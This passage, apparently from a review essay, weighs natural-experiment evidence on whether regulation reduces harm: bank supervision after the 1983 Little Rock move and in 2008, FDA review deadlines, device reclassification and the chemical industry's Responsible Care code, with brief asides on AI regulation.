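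### What counts as an accident in banking

The closest equivalent of an accident in banking is a bank failure. Correia and colleagues count a failure when the authorities close a bank and liquidate it or sell some or all of its deposit business to another bank. Kandrac and Schlusche also count institutions that the government kept open with financial aid, but not troubled institutions that merged with a stronger partner without aid.

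Bank failures vary in cost. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, lost an average of 23% of a failed bank's assets between 1993 and 2023. It lost nothing in 5% of failures and more than 60% of assets in 4%. A banking crisis, in which many banks fail together, does further damage by cutting off credit to firms and households that never dealt with the failed banks. Of the 846 failures in those years, 542 came in 2008 or later, most of them within a few years of the 2008 financial crisis. Researchers can learn less from failures that share a cause than from the same number of independent accidents.

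A failure is also the end of a slow process. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) reviewed the causes of bank failures and found that failures almost always follow poor fundamentals such as bad loans, whether or not depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Before deposit insurance, such runs often forced banks that were already insolvent to close, but rarely caused strong banks to fail. The date of a failure is therefore the date somebody closed the bank, which may be long after it lost the money.

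Regulation sets the rules for banks, such as the minimum capital they must hold. Capital, or equity, is a bank's assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Supervision means examining banks and enforcing the rules. It takes a good deal of judgment, because examiners must decide whether a loan that the bank lists at full value will be repaid. After an examination, American supervisors give the bank a confidential rating, called CAMELS, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Both natural experiments compare banks under the same federal rules, so they measure the effect of supervision rather than of the rules.

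### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

In the early 1980s, savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. Texans had lobbied since the 1950s to move it to Dallas, and in 1983 the national board agreed, citing better transport links. The office moved within months. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche 2018), a draft of the published paper, reports that 37 of the 48 people in the office's supervision division resigned rather than move. Only two of the remaining eleven worked in the field.

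The supervisors left for reasons unrelated to the health of the thrifts. The researchers compared about 170 federally chartered thrifts in the district with those in the other eleven districts, which had the same capital requirements and lending limits.

Some supervision continued. A separate staff of examiners, who checked thrifts' books but could not order changes, lost fewer people. Examinations per thrift fell by 28% in the year after the move, and many of the remaining visits lasted only part of a day instead of several days. In 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, compared with 22% nationally. The episode is better described as a very deep cut in supervision than as close to switching it off, which is how Kandrac and Schlusche put it.

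Congress had recently allowed thrifts to make more loans for commercial property and construction, which were riskier than home loans. The researchers used difference-in-differences to measure how far thrifts in the district moved into these investments between December 1983 and mid-1985. The ranges in the table come from versions of the model with different controls.

| Measure | Change relative to thrifts in other districts |
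|---|---|
| Risky property investments, share of assets | +3.3 to +5.0 percentage points |
| Total assets | +15% to +21% |
| Reported capital, share of assets | +0.2 to +0.4 percentage points |
| Low-quality items within that capital, share of assets | +1.0 to +1.3 percentage points |

Before the move, risky property investments made up 9.8% of assets at the average thrift in the district. The extra risk kept growing and exceeded 7 percentage points of assets by the end of 1985. Reported capital rose only because thrifts relied more on accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without these items, capital fell by about 1 percentage point of assets in the fullest model, a large fall for thrifts whose reported capital had averaged only 3.9% of assets.

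### Oil, and the examiners of 1986

The district included Texas and Louisiana, where oil money drove the property market, so a regional boom could have produced the same figures. Kandrac and Schlusche checked this by comparing Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, since neither depended much on oil. Risky investments rose by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points more in Arkansas. In the 2017 draft, they also compared the district with five other oil-producing states and found an increase of 2.9 to 4.1 points. Thrifts in Texas did not take on significantly more risk than those in the rest of the district.

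They also looked at commercial banks in the same five states, which had other supervisors, and found no significant increase in risky lending. The banks' estimates, 0.003 to 0.004, seem to be fractions and the thrifts' percentages, because the banks' standard errors are also hundreds of times smaller in a sample of about the same size. If so, the banks' risky lending rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, which is about a tenth of the increase at the thrifts rather than the thousandth they describe. The smaller increase at the banks is still good evidence against a purely regional explanation for the thrifts' risky lending.

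A harder problem is that only one district lost its supervisors. The study's standard errors allow for thrifts in the same county doing well or badly together, but the move affected the whole district at once. Anything else that affected thrifts there in late 1983 would bias the result, however many thrifts the sample contained. The comparisons with Missouri, the oil states and commercial banks rule out the most likely alternative explanations, so the effect on risk-taking is fairly convincing.

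In early 1986, the national board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations. For many thrifts, this was their first thorough examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous calendar year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The thrifts' risky investments then stopped growing relative to those in other districts.

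Kandrac and Schlusche take the halt as further evidence that thrifts respond to supervision. The timing is consistent with that, but the price of oil also fell by more than half in the first months of 1986, which would have discouraged property lending in Texas and Louisiana regardless of supervision. Repeating the comparison of Arkansas with Missouri for 1986 would help separate the two causes.

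### How many thrifts failed because of the move

Kandrac and Schlusche used thrifts in the other eleven districts to estimate how much each kind of risky asset raised the odds of failure. They then applied those estimates to the extra risk that this district's thrifts had taken, which gave 30% higher odds of failure. They could not simply compare failure rates across districts because a thrift failed when supervisors acted, and this district had so few supervisors left that insolvent thrifts stayed open.

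Outside the district, 26% of thrifts failed between 1983 and 1990, so the odds of failure were 0.26/0.74, or 0.35. Raising those odds by 30% gives 0.46, a probability of about 31%. The researchers estimate that the increase was 5 percentage points, or roughly 24 extra failures, and that these cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion.

They call this calculation naive, and it depends heavily on which estimates go into it. One of those estimates is that each extra percentage point of assets in construction loans raised the odds of failure by about 3%. With the average effects from the draft's tables, the same method gives an increase in the odds of only about 13% to 17%. The 30% figure presumably uses the larger effects that thrifts had reached by the end of 1985. The figure of 24 failures implies a base of about 480 thrifts, so it apparently extends results from federally chartered thrifts to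 state-chartered ones. The odds of failure plausibly rose, but the figure of 24 is a rough guess.

The evidence on the cost of each failure is more direct. Between 1983 and 1990, the district's failed thrifts cost the insurance fund 81% of their assets, compared with 36% in the next most expensive district. Failed commercial banks in the same five states cost no more than those elsewhere. After controlling for the condition of each thrift and of the local economy, the researchers still found that thrift failures in the district cost about 30 percentage points more. The odds that a failed thrift had been below the minimum capital requirement a year before it closed were two to three times as high in the district as in others, which suggests that supervisors there closed thrifts too late.

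This part of the study compares districts only after the move, because too few thrifts had failed before 1983 to measure a change. If the district's failures had always been unusually expensive, the estimate would overstate the effect of losing supervisors. Modern supervisors might also have a different effect. According to a later draft of the study, quoted in Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020), many people considered the thrifts' supervisor "the most ineffectual supervisor in the United States". The researchers argue that if even this supervisor limited risk, a better one should too.

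### Strict examiners in the crisis of 2008

Bank supervision has the same selection problem as workplace inspections. Supervisors examine troubled banks more often, and a larger share of those examinations is led by federal agencies. Federal agencies led 87% of examinations in a failing bank's last year, compared with 60% at all banks.

Correia and colleagues solved this with an instrumental variable based on the rotation of bank examiners. Many healthy state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state-led examinations, 12 or 18 months apart. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) had found that federal examiners give the same bank worse ratings than state examiners do. If a state had led a bank's last examination before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the next one was probably federal. The rotation therefore gave some banks stricter examiners by chance just as the crisis began.

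An early examination by a strict supervisor affected a bank for years. Supervisors were short of staff and concentrated on banks they had already marked as troubled, so these banks then had more and longer examinations. By the end of 2013 the banks had recorded the following differences, shown with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of strict supervision | Average |
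|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure by the end of 2013 | +3.2 percentage points (+1.9 to +4.5) | 3.4% |
| Days from Lehman's collapse to failure | −432 (−797 to −67) | 962 |
| Cost to the FDIC, share of a failed bank's assets | −9.2 percentage points (−18.8 to +0.4) | 22% |

The effect on the chance of failure is nearly as large as the average chance, and the sample of 3,610 banks is large enough to estimate it precisely. The effects on speed and cost are estimated from only 116 failures, and the interval for cost just includes zero. The effect on failure was about twice as large at banks in areas where house prices had fallen most (4.3 percentage points against 2.1), which makes sense if strict examiners were uncovering real losses.

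In conference slides also called *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) show that the banks due for a state examination and those due for a federal one looked almost identical at the end of 2007. In both groups, the average rating was 1.58, capital was 11% of assets, and 1.2% of loans were troubled. This is reassuring about what banks reported, but the comparison cannot detect a weakness in the instrument. The banks due for a strict examination after Lehman's collapse were the ones whose previous examination had been lenient, so some may have entered the crisis with more hidden losses. They would then have failed more often even if the next examiner had been no stricter than average.

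### Cheaper failures and the total bill

The researchers give several reasons why failures under strict supervision might cost less. Strictly supervised banks paid out less in dividends, a difference equal to 1.4% of their pre-crisis assets, leaving more to cover losses. Closing a bank sooner gave its managers less time to gamble on a recovery, which could explain at most about a third of the saving. More accurate accounts may also have made failed banks easier to sell. Strict supervisors probably also closed some healthier banks that lenient supervisors would have left open, and healthier banks are cheaper to close.

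That last reason makes the saving look better than it may be. Imagine a group of equal-sized banks under lenient supervision, of which 2% fail at a cost of 27% of their assets. Applying the study's estimates, strict supervision would raise the failure rate to 5.2% and lower the cost to about 18%. The loss for every $100 of assets held by the whole group would be

- lenient: 0.02 × $27 = $0.54
- strict: 0.052 × $18 = $0.94

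Each failure costs the insurance fund less, but the fund loses more in total by 2013. The baseline figures are invented, though in line with the study's averages. Strict supervision could still have been worth it if the banks that lenient examiners spared later failed, or kept lending to firms that could not repay. But strictness also reduced credit. According to the slides, lending grew by 5.8 percentage points less at strictly supervised banks between mid-2008 and the end of 2013, and lending to businesses by 6.5 points less. Correia and colleagues do not settle whether strictness was good on balance.

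All of these banks were also state-chartered and had less than $10 billion in assets. Larger banks can fail in other ways. Silicon Valley Bank had a satisfactory rating of 2 before it failed in March 2023.

### Why a count of failures can mislead

American supervisors usually close banks on Fridays. Of the 557 commercial banks that failed from 2000 onwards, all but 28 failed on a Friday, according to Correia and colleagues. Between 1865 and 1935, when depositors or owners usually decided when a bank closed, failures were spread evenly over the working week. Modern supervisors choose the date of a failure and, to some extent, which banks fail.

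Bank supervision works partly by changing banks' accounts. A bank has some discretion over when to report that a loan has gone bad, and examiners can make it report more bad loans. In the five years before a typical failure, a bank's capital falls by about 9 percentage points as a share of its assets, and about 4 of those points follow corrections to accounts the bank had already filed. Correia and colleagues explain in the abstract of a revised version of their paper that supervisors base closures on the capital in a bank's accounts, which supervision itself helps to determine.

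Suppose that two regions each have 20 insolvent banks. In the first, supervisors make the banks admit their losses and close 18 of them within a year. In the second, supervisors close 5 and let the other 15 stay open. The second region's failure count is less than a third of the first's, though its banks are in no better condition and its deposit insurer may face larger losses later. Judging supervisors by the number of failures would wrongly favor those in the second region. If the 15 remaining banks fail later, their failures may count against whoever is in charge by then.

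Bank supervisors influence the recorded outcome more directly than workplace inspectors do. In workplace inspections, the reporting effect changes only whether an employer records an injury that has already happened. In banking, the recorded accident is the closure, which the supervisor carries out. The underlying harm is the loss on bad loans, which nobody observes directly.

The same problem affects tests of whether supervisors can foresee failures. Banks rated 5 had about a 30% chance of failing within the next three years, while those rated 1 or 2 had almost none. This difference is partly because the authorities that rate banks also help decide which ones to close. The ratings predicted failures four to five years ahead less well than simple figures from banks' accounts, such as loan growth.

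Supervision can therefore raise or lower the number of failures, depending on when it happens. Supervisors can stop some bad loans before banks make them, and the thrifts that lost their supervisors in 1983 took more risk. After the losses have occurred, supervisors can only find them, and strict supervisors find more. In both studies, banks under weaker supervision closed later and cost more per failure. Total losses over a period long enough to include late failures would be a better measure than delay or cost per failure, because closing healthier banks would not lower the total.

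### More attention and a different agency

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) estimates the effect of supervisors spending more time on a bank. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each region, so the study compares banks that rank near the top of their region with banks of the same size that rank lower because their region has bigger banks. As Correia and colleagues summarise the results, banks that received more attention held safer loans and coped better with industry downturns, with no loss of growth or profit. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about banks' risk rather than how often they fail.

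Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2016) studied bank failures using the opening and closing of supervisors' field offices. Banks farther from their supervisor borrowed more relative to their capital and were more likely to fail, according to Kandrac and Schlusche. The pattern resembles what Amore and colleagues found at nuclear plants far from their regional NRC office. It also fits what happened to thrifts after 1983, and suggests that in ordinary times less supervision means more failures.

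Congress has also changed which agency supervises thrifts, which is a different intervention from changing the number of examiners. It replaced the thrifts' old national board with the Office of Thrift Supervision in 1989, then abolished that office after the 2008 crisis and moved its thrifts to other federal supervisors. Granja and Leuz (2024) used the abolition as a natural experiment and found that supervision could correct weaknesses in management and lending practices, after which banks lent more. Correia and colleagues, by contrast, found a fall in lending during the crisis, when banks had new losses to absorb. Granja and Leuz studied lending and management, so we cannot tell from their results whether the new supervisors made failures rarer.

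Mississippi is split between the Atlanta and St. Louis districts of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) compares bank failures in the two parts of the state during the panic of 1930. The Atlanta district lent quickly to banks in need, while the St. Louis district was much less willing, and banks survived at higher rates on the Atlanta side. This is a good comparison because state law was the same on both sides. But it measures the effect of emergency loans, not supervision, and a central bank that lends freely might be a strict or a lax supervisor.

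Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of discussion slides, lists current changes to American bank supervision: smaller supervisory teams, narrower examinations and higher thresholds for action against banks. If the cuts reach some regions before others for reasons unrelated to the banks' health, researchers could repeat the study of the Little Rock move with modern banks. They would need to wait several years and measure risk and losses as well as closures, because having fewer examiners may at first reduce the number of recorded failures.

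### A voluntary code for supervisors

The Basel Core Principles, the main non-binding standard in this field, apply to governments. An international committee of supervisors and central banks wrote the principles, which describe what good banking supervision requires, such as independence from politicians and the power to make banks correct problems. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess how well countries comply.

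Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2011), in *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness*, compared these assessments with the condition of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured soundness with the z-score:

z = (profit/assets + capital/assets) / standard deviation of profit/assets

A bank's Z-score is roughly how many standard deviations its profits would have to fall to use up its capital, so a higher score means a safer bank. Z-scores had no robust association with compliance with the Basel Core Principles for bank supervision, either overall or for any group of principles.

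The principles may make little difference, perhaps because a country can pass the recommended laws without enforcing them. But a comparison of countries is weak evidence either way. A government may adopt the principles because its banks are in trouble, which would hide a benefit, as targeted inspections do. The z-score also relies on the profits and capital that banks report. In the American data from the 2008 crisis, strict supervision lowered reported profits and capital by about 0.3 percentage points of assets each, because examiners made banks admit their losses. The thrifts that lost their supervisors in 1983 reported more capital while their true financial position got worse. Better supervision could therefore lower banks' z-scores at first, even as it made the banks safer.

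## Drug approval and the safety of approved drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug and, later, whether the drug needs a stronger warning or should leave the market. The agency therefore controls much of the record that researchers use to judge it, as bank supervisors do when they close banks. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards. The FDA disputed the figures, and the corrected ones show a smaller gap. Nobody seems to have used data to answer the bigger question of whether compulsory approval has made drugs safer in the first place.

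### What counts as an accident

Researchers who study drug safety mostly count market withdrawals, severe warnings and adverse-event reports. The strongest warning, the black-box warning, appears in a black border on the drug's label. Withdrawals and warnings record decisions about drugs rather than injuries, so a more alert agency would produce more of them for the same drugs. The manufacturer's cooperation also affects these counts. Until a 2007 law, the FDA could force a drug off the market but could do little else about it without the company's agreement, according to Psychiatric Times' *Last Minute Drug Approvals Linked to Postmarket Safety Issues*.

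Adverse-event reports are closer to actual injuries. Doctors, patients and manufacturers submit them when they suspect a drug has harmed somebody. But a count of reports doesn't account for how many people take the drug. If one drug has 2 million users and 400 reports, and another has 100,000 users and 100 reports, the first has four times as many reports but only a fifth as many per user.

Harm per dose is seldom known. Sales or insurance data can sometimes show how many doses people took, but the injuries a drug caused are harder to count. Many injuries are never reported to the FDA, and a report does not prove that the drug caused the injury, because people who take medicines are often already ill. If a heart drug slightly raises the risk of a heart attack, the extra attacks look just like those caused by the disease. Detecting them takes a large trial or a careful comparison with similar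 patients who did not take the drug, and researchers rarely have either for every drug approved under a given rule.

None of these measures includes people who suffered because a useful drug arrived late or never. The most famous study of drug regulation is about that harm.

### The 1962 law

Since 1938, American companies had had to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove that a new drug worked. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients gained from the new requirement.

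Peltzman related the number of new drugs before 1962 to the size of the market and used that relationship to predict how many would appear afterward. Fewer than half the predicted number appeared, and he attributed the shortfall to the 1962 law. He then looked for benefits in sales data. If doctors had been wasting patients' money on useless drugs, they would have abandoned many new drugs as they gained experience with them, and would have done so less often after 1962. He found little sign of this. He estimated that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

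Critics disputed both halves of the calculation. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) challenged the way he inferred benefits from sales. Others pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain and found that drug research had become less productive in both countries, but that the decline was steeper in the United States. This suggests that the law caused part, but not all, of the US decline. Supporters of strict review also argue that it can encourage new products, because approval gives buyers a reason to trust them.

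This debate is about how many drugs reached patients and what they were worth. Peltzman did not measure an accident rate, and there appears to be no credible estimate of how the 1962 law changed the harm that drugs do. The effect could go either way. A trial large enough to show that a drug works will also reveal more of its side effects, and keeping a useless drug off the market spares people its side effects. But a patient whose treatment is delayed for two years may be worse off than one who takes a small risk. The law covered every new drug at once, and few usable counts of drug injuries go back before 1962, so even a simple before-and-after comparison would be difficult. Such a comparison would also measure only the effect of adding a requirement to the safety test already in force since 1938.

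### Approvals that pile up before a deadline

By the early 1990s, the main complaint about the FDA was that it took too long to review drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications and spend the money on more staff. In return, the FDA promised to review 90% of applications within 6 months for "priority" drugs (those that improve significantly on existing treatments) and 12 months for the rest. Congress cut the 12-month limit to 10 when it renewed the programme in 1997. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

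Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007), in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, explain why a limit of this kind should make approvals bunch just before the deadline. A reviewer in the eleventh month of a 12-month review has a strong reason to finish, but has little reason to hurry by the thirteenth month, when the drug can no longer count towards the target.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They used a hazard model, like the one for reactor shutdowns, to estimate the chance in each month that a drug still under review would be approved. Once the 6-month limit existed, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and twelve times as likely as in its eighth. Before the law, there was no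 peak in the sixth month. For standard drugs, a peak appeared in the twelfth month after 1992 and moved to the tenth when the limit did. It is hard to explain this pattern by anything but the deadline.

The 2008 article examined whether the hurry made drugs less safe by comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs that it approved at any other time. The odds of a later black-box warning were 4.4 times as high for the near-deadline drugs (95% interval 1.2 to 20.5). The odds that the manufacturer would discontinue one of the drug's dosage forms were 3.3 times as high (1.5 to 7.5).

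The interval from 1.2 to 20.5 covers anything from a slight increase in the odds to a twentyfold one. It is so wide because few drugs receive such a warning. The sample held about 300 drugs, but the precision of the odds ratio depends mainly on how many received one, and only about two dozen did.

### The FDA's objections and the correction

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, approval near the deadline is normal and not a sign of unusual haste.

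Carpenter published corrected figures in a letter to the same journal a few months later. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives them alongside the originals.

| Drugs with a black-box warning or a safety withdrawal | Near the deadline | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original article | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected figures | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |

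Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA had itself missed "a whole bunch". The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups to three, from nearly five.

The corrected percentages come to about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others. A rough check puts the odds at 13/75 in the first group and 11/215 in the second, for an odds ratio of 3.4 with an interval from about 1.5 to 7.9. If three of the 13 had the wrong approval date and belonged in the other group, the ratio would fall to about 2 and its interval would include 1, the value for no difference.

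So the dispute about dates matters. Carpenter counts only 28% of the drugs as near-deadline approvals, while Throckmorton counts the vast majority. They may disagree partly about which deadline to use. Carpenter measures the deadline from the first submission, but a company that is turned down can apply again, which gives the FDA a new deadline.

### The 2012 follow-up

The 2012 paper also repeated the safety analysis with 337 drugs from 1993 to 2007. It adjusted for each drug's priority status, the disease it treats, the number of earlier drugs for that disease and the company's experience with the FDA. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

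| Outcome after approval | Near-deadline drugs relative to others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box warning (odds) | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons (odds) | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (number) | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Discontinued dosage form (odds) | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The result for warnings held up, at a lower level, but the result for dosage forms, which had the narrower of the two intervals quoted from 2008, did not. This isn't an independent replication, because Carpenter led both studies and most of the drugs must be the same.

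The main doubt is selection, because reviewers don't assign approval dates at random. They may approve an easy application early, while one with a puzzling safety signal may stay under review until the deadline forces a decision. Such a drug might have received a later warning even if reviewers had spent another six months on it. Controls such as the disease a drug treats and its priority status help only if they capture what made the application difficult, and reviewers know far more about a drug than that.

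Some evidence counts against this explanation. In the 2008 article, near-deadline drugs were no more likely to be the first of their kind. If difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs that missed the deadline should also have had more trouble afterwards than those that just met it, but in the 2007 paper they had less. Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that took equally long before 1992, when no deadline applied, and got similar results. This is probably the best of these tests because the drugs had similar review times, although medicine and the detection of side effects changed between the two periods.

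They suspect that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and consults outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of having to rush this stage. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. The evidence is weaker for drugs approved near their deadlines, because the difference was significant in only one of two models.

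The FDA has not accepted the finding. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, wrote the agency's published reply in 2008 and co-wrote Schick and others (2017). A later paper on approval dates cites both the reply and the 2017 paper as challenging the robustness of the original result. The FDA began to relax its review deadlines in 2008, which could have provided a new test. MM+M, a trade magazine, reported that the agency's director of new drugs had told reviewers they could miss a deadline by up to two months with management's permission. If deadlines cause safety problems, drugs approved near their deadlines should have had fewer such problems from then on, but the published sample ends too early to show whether they did.

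### December

Regulators also seem to rush when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea approve far more drugs in December than in any other month. In the American data, December accounts for 15% of approvals, almost twice the monthly average.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more adverse-event reports than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The American estimate, converted from logarithms, is 23% (interval 0% to 51%), and the European estimate is 18% (interval 6% to 32%). The researchers checked whether companies were timing their weakest applications to reach a busy reviewer. They found that drugs due for a decision in December did not have more reports unless they actually received the decision that month.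 The excess was also larger in years when regulators had left more of their approvals until the end of the year.

These are counts of reports, so a drug can look dangerous because many people take it. The American result held when the researchers adjusted for how widely people used each drug. But the confidence intervals may be too narrow. A drug that treats several diseases appears in the data once for each disease, and the standard errors account for similarity between drugs for the same disease but not for the same drug appearing more than once.

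Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure is the product of 77 December approvals a year, 1,200 reports per drug, a 20% excess in reports, and the 7.6% of reports that involve a death. This calculation counts every death in the excess reports as caused by the drug but omits unreported deaths, so I would not put much weight on it in either direction. The researchers say the overall effect on welfare is unclear, because a hurried review also gets good drugs to patients sooner.

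### Faster review as a whole

The studies of deadlines compare drugs reviewed under the same law, so they can't show whether the law as a whole made drugs more dangerous. The law also paid for more reviewers, and a larger staff can work faster without being less careful. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. Three studies published that year examined the law's overall effect on drug safety and reached different conclusions.

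Olson (2008), in *The Risk We Bear*, found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious adverse reactions, including reactions that led to hospitalisation or death. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, found no such effect on serious reports after controlling for how much people used each drug and how novel it was. Both studies rely on these reports, which are flawed data. Their results also depend on whether their controls account for the FDA's practice of deliberately speeding up reviews of drugs for the sickest patients, who have more medical crises whatever they take.

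In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and co-authors (2008) weighed the harm against the benefit of earlier access. They estimated that the user-fee law saved the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000. The second figure is meant as an extreme upper bound, since it attributes all the harm from those drugs to the law. But it leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with an inadequate warning, a failure that Carpenter's work suggests is more common.

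These results can all be partly right. Faster review could save lives on balance even if rushing decisions before a deadline causes avoidable harm. Carpenter and his co-authors argued in 2008 for keeping the fees and extra staff but relying less on deadlines.

### Medical devices under lighter rules

Medical devices offer a better natural experiment, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types and not others. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence before they go on sale. A company usually has to show only that a Class II device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and most Class I devices need no review.

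Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied types of medical device that moved down a regulatory class, such as soft contact lenses (from III to II) and ventilator tubing (from II to I). Rogers used a "stacked" difference-in-differences method, which makes a separate comparison for each rule change and pools the results, much as Baker and colleagues advise.

For many moves from Class II to Class I, the FDA chose device types whose past adverse-event scores fell below an undisclosed cutoff. Regression to the mean tends to make such types look worse afterwards, so Rogers compared them with Class I types that had similar scores, and found no difference in trends before the change. For moves from Class III to Class II, Rogers excluded changes that manufacturers had requested, because companies might ask just when they have a new product ready.

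After devices moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140% to 315% relative to the comparison groups. The yearly number of serious adverse events also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount. That number fell significantly after devices moved from Class II to Class I. Using insurance claims for some of the devices, Rogers reports that the safety finding holds after adjusting for how often doctors used them.

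Rogers attributes the surprising fall to the threat of lawsuits. Federal approval had given manufacturers some protection in court, which they lost when their devices moved to Class I. Two findings fit this explanation. Safety improved mainly at larger firms, which have more to lose in a lawsuit than small firms that can go bankrupt. A later round of deregulation, after the protection had already gone, produced no detectable change. Firms facing lawsuits may instead have become more reluctant to report injuries, although Rogers also found that patents for these devices began to mention safety more often.

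The evidence on riskier devices is much less reassuring than the paper's abstract, which says that severe adverse events "do not increase". Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version, described the estimates for moves from Class III to Class II as having "mixed signs, somewhat noisy". ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reported that hospitalisations linked to these devices had risen, with no change in deaths or life-threatening events. The estimates are too noisy to confirm or rule out an increase.

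Even the clearer result applies only to established, fairly safe products in a country where injured patients can sue. Rogers suggests that relaxing the rules early, while engineers are still discovering how a device fails, can raise the risk. Anyone applying these findings to the debate over approving AI models before release would have to decide whether a new model is more like an established product or a device whose failures engineers are still discovering.

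### Guidance without legal force

The FDA publishes a great deal of non-binding guidance on matters such as how to design a trial. No one appears to have estimated how any of it has affected the rate at which drugs or devices harm people. New guidance usually reaches every company at once, which leaves no comparison group. Following the guidance is also less voluntary than it looks, because the FDA will later judge the company's application.

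The review deadlines are a sort of non-binding standard for the regulator rather than for firms. No law requires the FDA to meet them, but they changed its behaviour within a few years because missing them put at risk the fees and the jobs they funded.

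## Voluntary safety codes in the chemical industry

A trade association's safety code covers only its members, so researchers can compare them with other firms. The best-known example is Responsible Care, which American chemical companies adopted after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) estimated that the program cut accidents at members' plants by 69%, though the estimate is imprecise and relies on a debatable instrumental variable. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant change in accidents after 2005, when the association began to require outside certification.

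### What members promised and who checked

In industry polls, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no firm could repair its reputation alone. The main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership, though joining the association remained voluntary. In 1990, members made up fewer than a tenth of the firms in King and Lenox's data but owned about a third of the plants. More than 150 companies took part in Responsible Care in 2023, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*.

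Like the AI developers' scaling policies, the code has no legal force. It originally had ten guiding principles and six codes of practice, which covered process safety, workers' health, pollution, emergency planning, distribution and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. The codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

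At first, each member assessed its own progress once a year, without outside checks, and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. From 1996, people from other chemical companies reviewed each member's management systems, but these reviews were not audits and did not look for breaches of regulations.

In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, an earlier version of their article, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) describe how a campaign group tested members' promise to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the group telephoned 192 of the members' plants with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The group repeated the exercise in 1998, after the peer reviews had begun, and found that just 25% of plants were willing and able to share the required information.

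The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but Li and colleagues report that it never expelled any. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another. The association relied mainly on embarrassment, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It had chief executives discuss their progress in front of their peers.

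### The estimated fall in accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran collected data on 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that employers had to report to OSHA because at least one person died or three went to hospital. They found only 304 such accidents in 23,780 yearly plant records.

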